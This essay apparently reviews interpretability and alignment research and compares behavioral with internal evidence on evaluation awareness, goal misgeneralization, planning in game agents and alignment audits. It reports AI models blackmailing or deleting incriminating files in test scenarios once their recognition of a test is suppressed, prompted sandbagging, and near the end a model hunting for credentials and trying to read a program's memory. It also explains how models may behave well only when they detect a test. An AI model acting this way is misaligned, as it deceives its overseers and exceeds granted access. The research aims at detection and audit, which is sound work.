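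Even when behavioral evidence convinces everyone that a model sabotaged an experiment, they may still disagree about whether it will do so again. The model might have misunderstood the instructions, or it might sabotage any research that could lead to its replacement. The right response depends on which explanation is correct.

Friedman and Duede argue that interpretability researchers should first study how a model's behavior changes as they vary its training, instructions, prompts, tools and earlier conversation. They criticize the program in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which aims to identify an AI system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes toward propositions. They cite an experiment in which models gave an opinion on banning single-use plastics and then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the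 stated opinions and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about such issues, which researchers could establish without deciding whether the models believed anything.

Their best example comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects with an electric field, and researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, researchers learned that prey produce much more localized signals. When they applied localized signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

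This is a strong case for studying behavior early, but not for letting it overrule internal evidence. The scientists formed a hypothesis by watching the fish hunt, then tested it by examining the brain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) likewise calls the division between behavioral and mechanistic approaches misleading, because behavioral data help researchers sketch plausible mechanisms. Friedman and Duede accept that behavior in one context may not carry over to another, and see the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution. But anyone who deploys a model has to expect untested contexts, and deciding which of them resemble the tested ones requires a hypothesis about what the model responds to.

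Another argument is that large models are too complicated to explain. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a model's weights can take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough to understand will leave out the unusual cases where the risks often lie. But a finite set of behavioral tests will also miss most unusual cases. The article itself proposes studying and editing patterns of activity across many neurons, which would still provide internal evidence, at a higher level of description.

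Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, address a more practical question, which is when society should allow an AI system to be used. They argue that explaining how a model works should not be the deciding condition. Patients trust surgeons without a theory of how surgeons think, because there are exams, supervision, malpractice law and ways to revoke a license. For AI they propose "calibrated verification", which has six requirements:

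- The authorization covers a specific use, not the model in general.
- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- Someone monitors the system after release.
- A named party is responsible for it.
- People affected by its decisions can challenge them.
- There are conditions, set in advance, for withdrawing it.

Each requirement scores 1 if the deployment meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. Excellent test results therefore can't make up for a lack of monitoring. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study of performance after release.

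They argue that understanding a model doesn't guarantee control over it, and cite a 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues found between what a model detected internally and what it reported. That figure seems to be a probe's AUROC minus the share of hazards the model flagged. These measure different things, so the size of the gap means little. The failed attempts to correct the model's answers by editing its activations support their point better.

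Authorizing an AI system for only one use reduces the need to extrapolate but doesn't eliminate it. Konrad and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one beyond its abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer. It is hard to tell in advance which tasks AI can do, so defining an approved use already involves a hypothesis about its abilities.

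Monitoring can reveal that the hypothesis was wrong, but only after the system has failed. That may be acceptable for a system that drafts letters, since someone can correct a bad letter, but much less so when the first failure could be irreversible, as with a model that behaves well until it gets a chance to do serious damage. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals may be the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and would require evidence from inside the model wherever it is the only reliable signal.

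## Faults in behavioral tests, and the case for letting internal evidence prevail

Whether internal evidence is ever the only reliable signal depends on what behavioral tests can establish. The main argument for letting internal evidence prevail is that a model could recognize when it is being tested and behave well only then.

### A theorem about finite tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the argument into a theorem. Let *θ* stand for whatever determines how a model would act in every situation, including situations nobody tests. The model takes action *a* with probability *π*_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*), where *h* is the interaction so far and *z* is any cue that correlates with being tested, such as the style of the prompt. A set of tests, *E*, covers a finite set of interactions, *H*_E. The theorem has three assumptions:

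1. The tester observes behavior only on *H*_E.
2. The possible models include some whose behavior depends on *z*.
3. Two of the possible models, *θ* and *θ*′, behave identically on *H*_E and differently elsewhere.

Therefore, no behavioral test limited to *H*_E can tell *θ* from *θ*′. The probability of a transcript depends on the probabilities of the tester's inputs, the cue and the model's actions, which are the same for both models. Every possible set of results therefore has the same probability under *θ* as under *θ*′.

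The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. If two models behave identically on every test, the tests can't distinguish them, whether or not either model can recognize a test. The same applies to internal tests, because two models could match on every activation that researchers inspect and still differ on an input the researchers never run. The theorem alone is therefore no reason to prefer internal evidence.

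If a system can recognize tests, the situations left untested may be those of real use. Good results on a large random sample of inputs are normally evidence about the rest. Santos-Grueiro shows how this can fail, using simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge during testing but appear only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, they failed 0.009 and 0.008 percent of the time, respectively. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024 and 48.4 percent.

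More tests with guardrails would never have exposed the second agent, but tests without them would have. Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behavior can change between testing and deployment:

*V* ≤ √(2 × *I*(*Z*; *R*))

*V* is the largest gap between the probability of any kind of behavior in testing and its probability in deployment. *I*(*Z*; *R*) is how much information the model's observations carry about whether it is in testing or deployment, assuming both are equally likely. If a cue is right 55 percent of the time, *I* is about 0.005 (in natural-log units), and *V* is at most 10 percentage points. With a cue that is right 99 percent of the time, a model could misbehave in 99 percent of deployment cases and only 1 percent of tests.

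Testers can therefore reduce the problem without looking inside the model, by making tests harder to recognize. Internal evidence is most valuable when they can't do this, for example because a realistic test would require giving the model a real chance to cause serious harm.

Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. It chose the right label every time on new questions. But when the announcements were worded differently, only 15.9 percent of its outputs had the right label, and about two-thirds had no valid label. Rewording the instructions was enough to show that the model had learned to respond to particular wording rather than to the difference between a test and real use.

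### A bias that one behavioral test missed

A behavioral test can also fail because it varies the wrong thing. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) asked language models to judge whether 1,000 loan applicants were good or bad credit risks. In the behavioral test, they changed only the gender listed in each application. Llama-3.1-8B rated women 0.69 percentage points less likely than men to be bad credit risks, which suggests very little bias.

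For the internal test, the researchers set the listed gender to "unknown" and steered the model. They derived a vector from sentences containing gender stereotypes, removed each activation's existing component along that vector, and then added different amounts in the masculine or feminine direction. Steering from the neutral point to the feminine end lowered the predicted probability of bad credit by about 5.11 points.

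To find out whether this reflected a real bias, Cyberey and colleagues ran a second behavioral test. They gave the applicants first names and used US birth records to determine how strongly each name is associated with one gender. For names given almost exclusively to girls or to boys, the gap was 4.26 points in the same direction. It shrank to 1.26 points when they included names that were at least 90 percent female or male. In a version of Llama adapted for finance, the listed gender and the steering suggested biases in opposite directions, and the test with names suggested a bias in the same direction as the steering.

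These results support the hypothesis that the models respond to associations with gender more than to the gender field itself. The agreement in direction is better evidence than the similar sizes of the effects, because the steering figure covers only half the range from masculine to feminine, while the figure for names is the whole difference between two groups. Names can also suggest an applicant's age or background. Adding them changed the share of variation in predictions explained by other factors, such as credit history, by up to 7 percentage points, compared with 1 point for steering.

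Steering was the better guide here, although someone who thought to use names could have found the bias without it. The disagreement remained unresolved on another task, in which the models had to decide whether to convict a defendant on the basis of a single statement. When the prompt gave the speaker's race, Llama convicted Black speakers 14.44 points less often than white speakers. But steering toward a direction for Black racial identity raised the conviction rate, with a score of 3.21, and a vector from another dataset gave 2.69.

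Cyberey and colleagues count the two vectors' consistency as a strength of their method. But the vectors could agree because they share a flaw. The behavioral result could also be correct, since a model might overcorrect for prejudice when a prompt mentions race and still respond to racial associations when it doesn't. Always preferring the internal evidence would mean dismissing a 14-point effect that could matter to any defendant whose race appears in the prompt.

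### Measuring a suspicion that the model does not state

Evaluation awareness is harder to check than gender bias because it has no equivalent of birth records. In the blackmail case, the evidence came from a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns activations into text, and another copy turns the text back into activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train these copies in two stages. In the first stage, they take activations from many texts and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what the model has read up to each point. They then train one copy to produce the summary from the activation and the other to produce the activation from the summary. In the second stage, they reward accurate reconstructions. Without the first stage, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

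The two copies could develop a private code hidden in ordinary-looking sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

More seriously, the verbalizer is itself a language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Given an activation that represents blackmail and an impending shutdown, it might describe the scene as part of a safety test, even if the model under study never represented it that way.

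To measure awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description of the activation at each one. Another model judged whether any of the descriptions referred to a test, and a single such description was enough to count the whole transcript as aware. They then varied how likely the model was to believe it was being tested, in three ways:

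- They compared evaluations with real use. Internal awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated any suspicion. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, the method flagged 2, both of which were about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model toward or away from recognizing a test. Measured awareness rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.
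- They rewrote prompts to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results show that the measure responds to the right kinds of changes, but they don't fully rule out that the verbalizer is guessing. A more realistic prompt also contains fewer cues from which the verbalizer could guess that the prompt is a test. Steering toward recognition adds test-related content to the activations, so detecting that content shows that the verbalizer can read it, but not that it was there before steering.

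The percentages mean little on their own. If 1 description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, checking 50 descriptions per transcript would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

On the blackmail evaluation, internal awareness was lower than stated awareness. One reason is that the model's remark about being tested takes up only a few words of a response thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss it. But even the descriptions of tokens right beside the remark didn't mention a test. The behavioral evidence was more sensitive here, so anyone who trusted the internal measure over the transcript would have underestimated the model's suspicion.

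A simpler tool gives some independent support. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

This matrix gives the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change to an activation *h* on the final layer's activations at the same token and later ones. Multiplying *h* by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The lens can add much less content that isn't in the activation than a verbalizer can, because it applies the same matrix to every activation at a given layer.

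The researchers used the lens to measure awareness by comparing its scores for "fictional" and "simulation" with those for 100 unrelated words. On Opus 4.6, this measure separated the tokens the autoencoder had flagged from other tokens with an AUROC of 85.3 percent. It also responded as expected to the same steering and realistic rewrites. The blackmail evaluation had one of the four highest lens scores, so the autoencoder's low result there probably reflects a weakness of the autoencoder measure. The lens has a weakness too, since "fictional" might also score highly when a model is discussing a novel.

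### What happened when researchers suppressed the recognition

A model that recognizes a test may or may not behave differently as a result. Anthropic investigated this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and published the results in the model's system card, a report on its safety testing. In 100 invented scenarios, the model had an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting files that incriminated it. It did nothing wrong in any of them, but mentioned being tested in more than 80 percent.

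Anthropic then steered the model against 14 directions that seemed related to recognizing a test. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 1 to 5 percent of scenarios and at most 8 or 9 percent. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent without steering.

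The effect varied between sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test before steering | Misbehaved before steering | Highest rate after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The global workspace researchers tested the same model on the blackmail scenario. The Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails, before it wrote anything. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments from the model's activations and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model wrote that it was being tested in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7 percent, up from 0 of 180.

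If the edit had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the edited half would be about 1 in 10,000. The runs aren't fully independent, because they share six prompts, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The model still declined in most of the edited runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, suggests that the model may have behaved well originally partly because it knew it was being tested.

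### Other explanations for the misbehavior

Suppressing the model's recognition of tests may have caused the misbehavior simply by disturbing the model. To check, Anthropic also steered against ten random sparse-autoencoder features at the same strength as the test-related ones. This reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misbehavior, so a strong edit alone is not enough to cause it.

However, the control is incomplete because Anthropic matched the strength of the random features to that of the other features, but not to that of the four vectors from paired prompts. One of those vectors produced the system card's example in which the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics,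 or may have weakened its reasoning.

The reported results of the blackmail experiment compare edited runs with unedited ones. A stricter comparison would remove the directions for 28 unrelated words. The same researchers used this kind of control in another experiment, in which a model was supposed to avoid naming a certain country. Suppressing the model's representation of that country made it name the country more often, and suppressing the representation of a different country had a much smaller effect.

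Random controls can't rule out that a vector combines recognition of tests with something else, such as a tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behavior, and the features don't appear to represent it. But what activates a feature is only partial evidence of what suppressing it will do.

It is also possible that *writing* "this is a test" restrains the model, and that the edits work by preventing it from writing this. In Anthropic's longer simulated conversations, settings with fewer mentions of tests tended to have more misbehavior, which fits either explanation. The file-deletion example suggests that writing it isn't essential, because the unsteered model refused to delete the files even though it didn't mention a test.

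Unedited runs avoid the problem of unnatural activations. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes misbehaved without steering. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four test-related features predicted misbehavior slightly better than chance. This suggests that the features play some part in normal behavior, but they account for little of the difference between good and bad responses.

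A positive control requires a model whose behavior outside tests is already known. Tim Hua and co-authors created such a model for an ICLR 2026 paper. They trained it to add type hints, optional notes about the kinds of data a program uses, more often when it was being tested than when it was deployed. When they steered the model against recognizing the test, it wrote code as it did in deployment, even if the prompt contained a cue that it was being tested. They derived the steering vector from the model before this training, so the method didn't depend on knowing what the training had added.

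This shows that steering can reveal how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. The result is weaker evidence about blackmail, because Hua and co-authors had trained the model to make its use of type hints depend on whether it was being tested. Nobody knows whether Sonnet 4.5 has a comparable tendency to blackmail people outside tests.

### Recognizing a test and acting on it

A direction that appears to represent test recognition may only reflect the wording of the prompts used to find it. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a direction in layer 24 separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of about 99 percent when their wording resembled that of the prompts used to find it. With new wording, its AUROC fell to 63.5 percent, about the same as for controls such as prompt length. A direction in layer 12 still reached 89.8 percent, so it seems to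 have captured something more general.

The same experiment tested whether these directions affected sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which the model had been prompted to do. Steering along the layer-12 direction changed its accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, no more than random directions did. Steering at layer 24 changed accuracy by about 11 points, but the change was the opposite of what was predicted, and random directions had effects just as large. Without the random directions for comparison, the 11-point change could have looked like an important discovery.

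The result is another example of a state that researchers can read but the model may not use. It doesn't show that test recognition never causes sandbagging, because the steering was weak and the experiment used only one small model and one kind of prompt.

The results for Claude support the same conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that named particular coding and science benchmarks, but a model can recognize an exam question without changing its answer. In the financial-crime scenarios, steering sometimes further reduced mentions of a test, and the model still never misbehaved. A high awareness score is therefore a reason to investigate whether a good result depends on that awareness, but it doesn't justify discarding the result.

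### How far these cases favor internal evidence

Internal evidence has a clear advantage when a model represents a prompt as a likely test but doesn't mention this in its output, because the transcript may contain no sign of it. Researchers can also edit activations to change that representation without changing the prompt.

But internal evidence does not settle what Sonnet 4.5 would do if it believed the blackmail scenario was real. The experiment's result was itself a change in behavior, and interpreting it requires comparing what different hypotheses predict. If recognizing the test had no influence, removing that recognition should have left the blackmail rate at zero. If recognition were the only thing preventing blackmail, most of the edited runs should have ended in blackmail. The model blackmailed in 7 percent of the edited runs and raised ethical objections in many of the others,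 which best fits recognition being one of several restraints.

Each rejected hypothesis could still be saved by blaming an auxiliary assumption. Recognition might have no influence if the edit caused blackmail by disturbing the model, and removing unrelated words would help check this. Recognition might instead be the main restraint if the edit stopped the model from mentioning the test but left much of the recognition in place. Measuring the remaining recognition with a different tool would help check that.

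A more realistic scenario would test the mechanism from the other side. Researchers could rewrite the blackmail scenario until both the transcripts and the internal measures showed little suspicion, and then count attempts at blackmail without editing any activations:

| Blackmail in scenarios the model finds convincing | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| None in many runs | The edit caused blackmail by some other route |
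| About 7 percent | Recognition is one of several restraints |
| Much more than 7 percent | The edit left much of the recognition in place, or the rewrite added new pressure to blackmail |

This experiment needs internal evidence to check that the model finds the scenario convincing, and behavioral evidence to show what it then does. Until someone runs it, 7 percent is only the rate for an edited model in an artificial scenario, not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in real use. Anthropic likewise concludes that researchers would need to see how a model acts in fully realistic tests even if they perfectly understood its behavior in contrived ones.

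## Two game-playing agents: a maze solver and a Sokoban player

It is hard to define exactly what it means for a language model to believe it is being tested. Goals and plans are easier to define in a simple game, where a goal can be a square on a grid and a plan can be a list of moves. Researchers have closely studied two agents trained to play such games by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards.

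### A maze solver with more than one goal

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so heading for the corner worked about as well as heading for the cheese. They then tested the agent with the cheese somewhere else, a kind of test that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces to Evan Hubinger in 2019. The agent often ignored the cheese and went toward the corner. Someone who saw only those runs could reasonably conclude that the corner was its goal.

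Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a layer about halfway through the same network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze.

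If the agent's only goal were the corner, these edits should not have redirected it. Its behavior alone also refutes that hypothesis. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the corner block and the agent had to choose between the two paths, and it reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them. Behavior and internals seemed to conflict partly because people focused only on the failures.

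Their own hypothesis is that the agent has several goals and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues. Three distances predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the length of the path between those last two. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was longer. They infer that seeing cheese nearby attracts the agent even when the path to it is long. The evidence for this is weak, since leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and that distance had no effect in some of the other networks they checked.

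This hypothesis accounts for both the trips to the corner and the channels that track cheese. It also predicts that the agent should follow a false cheese location under the same conditions as a real one. In the examples Mini and colleagues show, the agent behaved as predicted, following activations copied from a maze with cheese near the corner and ignoring those from a maze with cheese far from it. More generally, edits were less likely to succeed the further the target was from the path to the corner. However, the agent rarely visits squares far from that path even without edits, and the edits made it more likely to reach squares at every distance, so this pattern is weak evidence that the agent switches between goals. A stricter test would apply the formula fitted to real cheese to the edited locations and check whether it predicts which edits the agent follows.

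Some results count against the stronger claim that the 11 channels carry the cheese's location and nothing else. If they did, swapping in activations from a maze with cheese in the same place would never change the agent's move, but it did in 11 percent of cases. The agent also gets information about the cheese from outside these channels, because moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did.

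Another experiment helps to separate what the agent perceives from what it pursues. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. These results make more sense if the vector represents cheese at a certain place, because adding it would then only repeat what the agent already sees. If the vector represented how strongly the agent pursues cheese, we would expect adding it to make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. In most of the mazes they show, subtracting the vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position.

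*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a similar separation for a language model in a grid world. It uses probes to recover the agent's internal map, then evaluates the agent's moves against both that map and the real one. An agent with the right goal may still take a wrong turn because its internal map is inaccurate.

The corner is harder to find inside the network. Mini and colleagues could push the agent toward it with a steering vector, but subtracting the same vector did not keep the agent away. There may be no representation of the corner to remove, since the corner never moves and a network could instead learn a general tendency to go up and right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more broadly that a goal is partly defined by the environment and need not be fully encoded in an agent's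 internals. Failing to find the corner in the activations would therefore be poor evidence that the agent does not pursue it.

### The planning hypothesis in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid of walls and floor. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network called DRC that plays the game very well. It is "model-free", meaning nobody gave it a model of how its moves change the game. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

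DRC solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps at the start. It may use the time to plan, but a collection of learned rules of thumb might also benefit from extra computation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions for planning: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The paper proposes that DRC's plan consists of two labels for each square. One gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never".

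The hypothesis predicts that extra thinking time will improve the agent's play most when it has to look far ahead. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter later. With corridors two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. With corridors 14 squares long, it needed three extra thinking steps to do so.

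The internal predictions are that probes can find the plan, that the plan improves with time, and that editing it changes the route. Bush and colleagues trained small probes to predict each label from the 32 activations at the matching square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of the information they decoded. The decoded plans also became more accurate during five extra steps of computation.

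To edit a plan, the researchers steered the activations at a square with the probe's vector for the desired label. They tested this on 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers marked the short route "never" and added a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

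| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors alone made the agent take the long way in about 30 percent of the path levels, though this varied widely between vectors.

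The most informative experiment connected the two sets of predictions. Bush and colleagues made another 200 levels with corridors that the agent could block. The agent solved most of them when given extra time, but none without it. If extra time helps by improving the plan, then writing the missing part of the plan into the activations should help too. This intervention let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, with no extra time. However, editing only the box's direction in the second layer was no better than adding random vectors, so the layers seem to have different roles.

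### What the failures count against

Several results did not fit the simplest version of the hypothesis. They count against different parts of it, or against assumptions behind the tests:

| Failure | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| After a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the agent sometimes kept its old plan | The claim that it keeps comparing its plan with alternatives |
| Decoded plans often had missing or wrong arrows | The claim that it completes a plan before moving, or the assumption that the probe reads the whole plan |
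| Edits to a box's route failed in 19 to 44 percent of cases | The claim that this plan determines the route, or the assumption that the edit replaced all of it |
| Very strong edits worked less well | The assumption that edited activations stay close to natural ones |

None of these failures shows that the agent does not plan. Bush and colleagues suggest that the wall failure may occur because the agent treats some routes as finished and stops searching. The agent did change its plan when a new wall blocked it, which fits this explanation, but they did not test the explanation directly.

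A more serious conflict appeared on harder levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and edited it at about 24,000 points. They used a more careful edit, which adds only as much of a probe's vector *p* to the activations *h* as it takes to raise the probe's score to a chosen level *α*:

*h*′ = *h* + *p* × max(0, *α* − *h*·*p*) / ‖*p*‖²

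Their probe predicted the agent's own movements fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of predicted moves that are right with the share of actual moves the probe finds.) But edits based on that probe produced the intended move only 7.1 percent of the time. For box movements, the F1 score was 86.4 and edits worked 49.3 percent of the time. Some box edits failed because the agent would not make a push that trapped the box. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the success rates rose to 20.7 percent for the agent and 82.5 percent for boxes.

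The probe could read the agent's path, but editing that path seldom had any effect. Either the network made little use of that part of the plan, or the probe was reading the wrong activations. Testing the same hypothesis with a different tool can distinguish these explanations. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that individual channels represent future moves in a particular direction. Editing the channels for the agent's movements worked 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for edits using the probe. The probe had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

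The comparison is imperfect because the probe results come from hard levels and the channel results seem to come from medium ones. But edits to box movements improved only from 82.5 to 86.3 percent, so easier levels probably don't account for the whole gain. Many of the remaining failures occurred because the channels for the agent's own path matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

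### How the network builds a plan

Identifying the channels allowed the researchers to examine the weights that connect them. The network starts partial routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them toward each other one square at a time. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it. When a box has several possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress one another until the strongest dominates.

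Erasing the memory of the Sokoban network's 59 plan-holding channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Forcing the activations at a wall to be positive made the network plan a route through the wall. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left two competing routes active at the same time.

That competition is evidence against an earlier conclusion. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues failed to find a representation of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not choose among competing plans. The later work suggests that the strength of a route's activations largely represents how good the route is, so there may have been no separate value for a probe to find.

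In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a trained Sokoban agent to a team of AI systems and asked whether it plans. The researchers withheld the findings of Bush and colleagues and turned off internet access. On average, the systems recovered 75.8 percent of 11 findings. They were better at finding concepts they could read from the agent's activations than at editing those concepts, and they did not discover that the agent searches from both ends. This work provides some independent support for the probe results, although the systems may have seen the original paper in training.

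Knowing how the agent extends its plans also explained a behavioral failure. The agent solved long but simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on anything larger, however long it had to think. The activations inside the network faded as a route got longer, and extra thinking time stopped helping once they had faded. The researchers predicted that strengthening the weights that maintain a route would help, and multiplying them by 1.2 allowed the network to solve zigzags up to 25 by 25.

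The planning hypothesis would also explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. If it circles to gain time to plan, it should circle less when given that time in advance. Making it think for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles. The decoded plans were also worse than usual when a circle began, and improved faster during circles than at other times.

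### Does the agent prefer short routes?

The clearest disagreement between behavior and internals is about route length. The agent usually pushes a box along the shortest route, and its training penalized every step. The obvious hypothesis from its behavior is that it compares the lengths of possible routes and chooses the shortest.

Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of such a comparison in the channels that hold the plan. They proposed that the agent usually takes the first route to connect a box with a target. Routes grow one square at a time, so the shorter one normally connects first. The two hypotheses therefore predict the same choice in most ordinary levels, but differ if a long route gets a head start.

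The researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and wrote most of both routes into the network's starting state. They varied how many squares each still had to cover:

| Squares left on the long route | Squares left on the short route | Prediction if it compares lengths | Prediction if the first to connect wins | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Short | Tie | Long |
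| 3 | 2 | Short | Short | Short |

The first result refutes the hypothesis that the agent always prefers the shorter route, unless the artificial starting state disrupted the comparison. The second result makes disruption a less convincing explanation, because a difference of one square changed the agent's choice even though the starting state was just as artificial.

The rival hypothesis also needs a further assumption, because a tie does not explain why the long route won. The researchers attribute the win to the network's stronger weights for extending a route in a straight line, which gave the long route higher activations when it arrived. A better test would give the long route a clear lead on many levels, including some where the short route is straighter. One level can show that the agent is able to choose the longer route, but not how often the first route to connect wins.

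The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other DRC networks that the researchers trained separately. But their account doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its plan.

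## What this means for alignment audits

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden or unintended goals or behaviors. Auditors usually start with a vague worry rather than a precise hypothesis, and they have many transcripts to search before the deadline for deciding whether to release the model.

### How Anthropic combines the two kinds of evidence

Two system cards that Anthropic published in 2026 show how one developer does this. The April card covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The June card covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards.

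Much of the evidence in both cards is behavioral. For Mythos Preview, another Claude model summarized several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how concerning they were, and an automated auditor tested the model in invented scenarios. The internal evidence comes from probes or sparse-autoencoder features, which flag transcripts where a concept such as deception is unusually active, and from steering and a natural language autoencoder, which researchers then use to study the worst transcripts. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training, and an AI investigator looked for places where the natural language autoencoder's text didn't match the model's stated reasoning.

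The autoencoder's text can be false, so a search on this scale will find some mismatches by chance. A striking mismatch is therefore a good reason to form a hypothesis, but weak evidence that it is true.

Anthropic pursued one such hypothesis with an early version of Mythos Preview. A user had asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user insisted that the model had done this before, it searched the computer for credentials, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" activated at several points, most strongly when the model suggested reading the program's memory.

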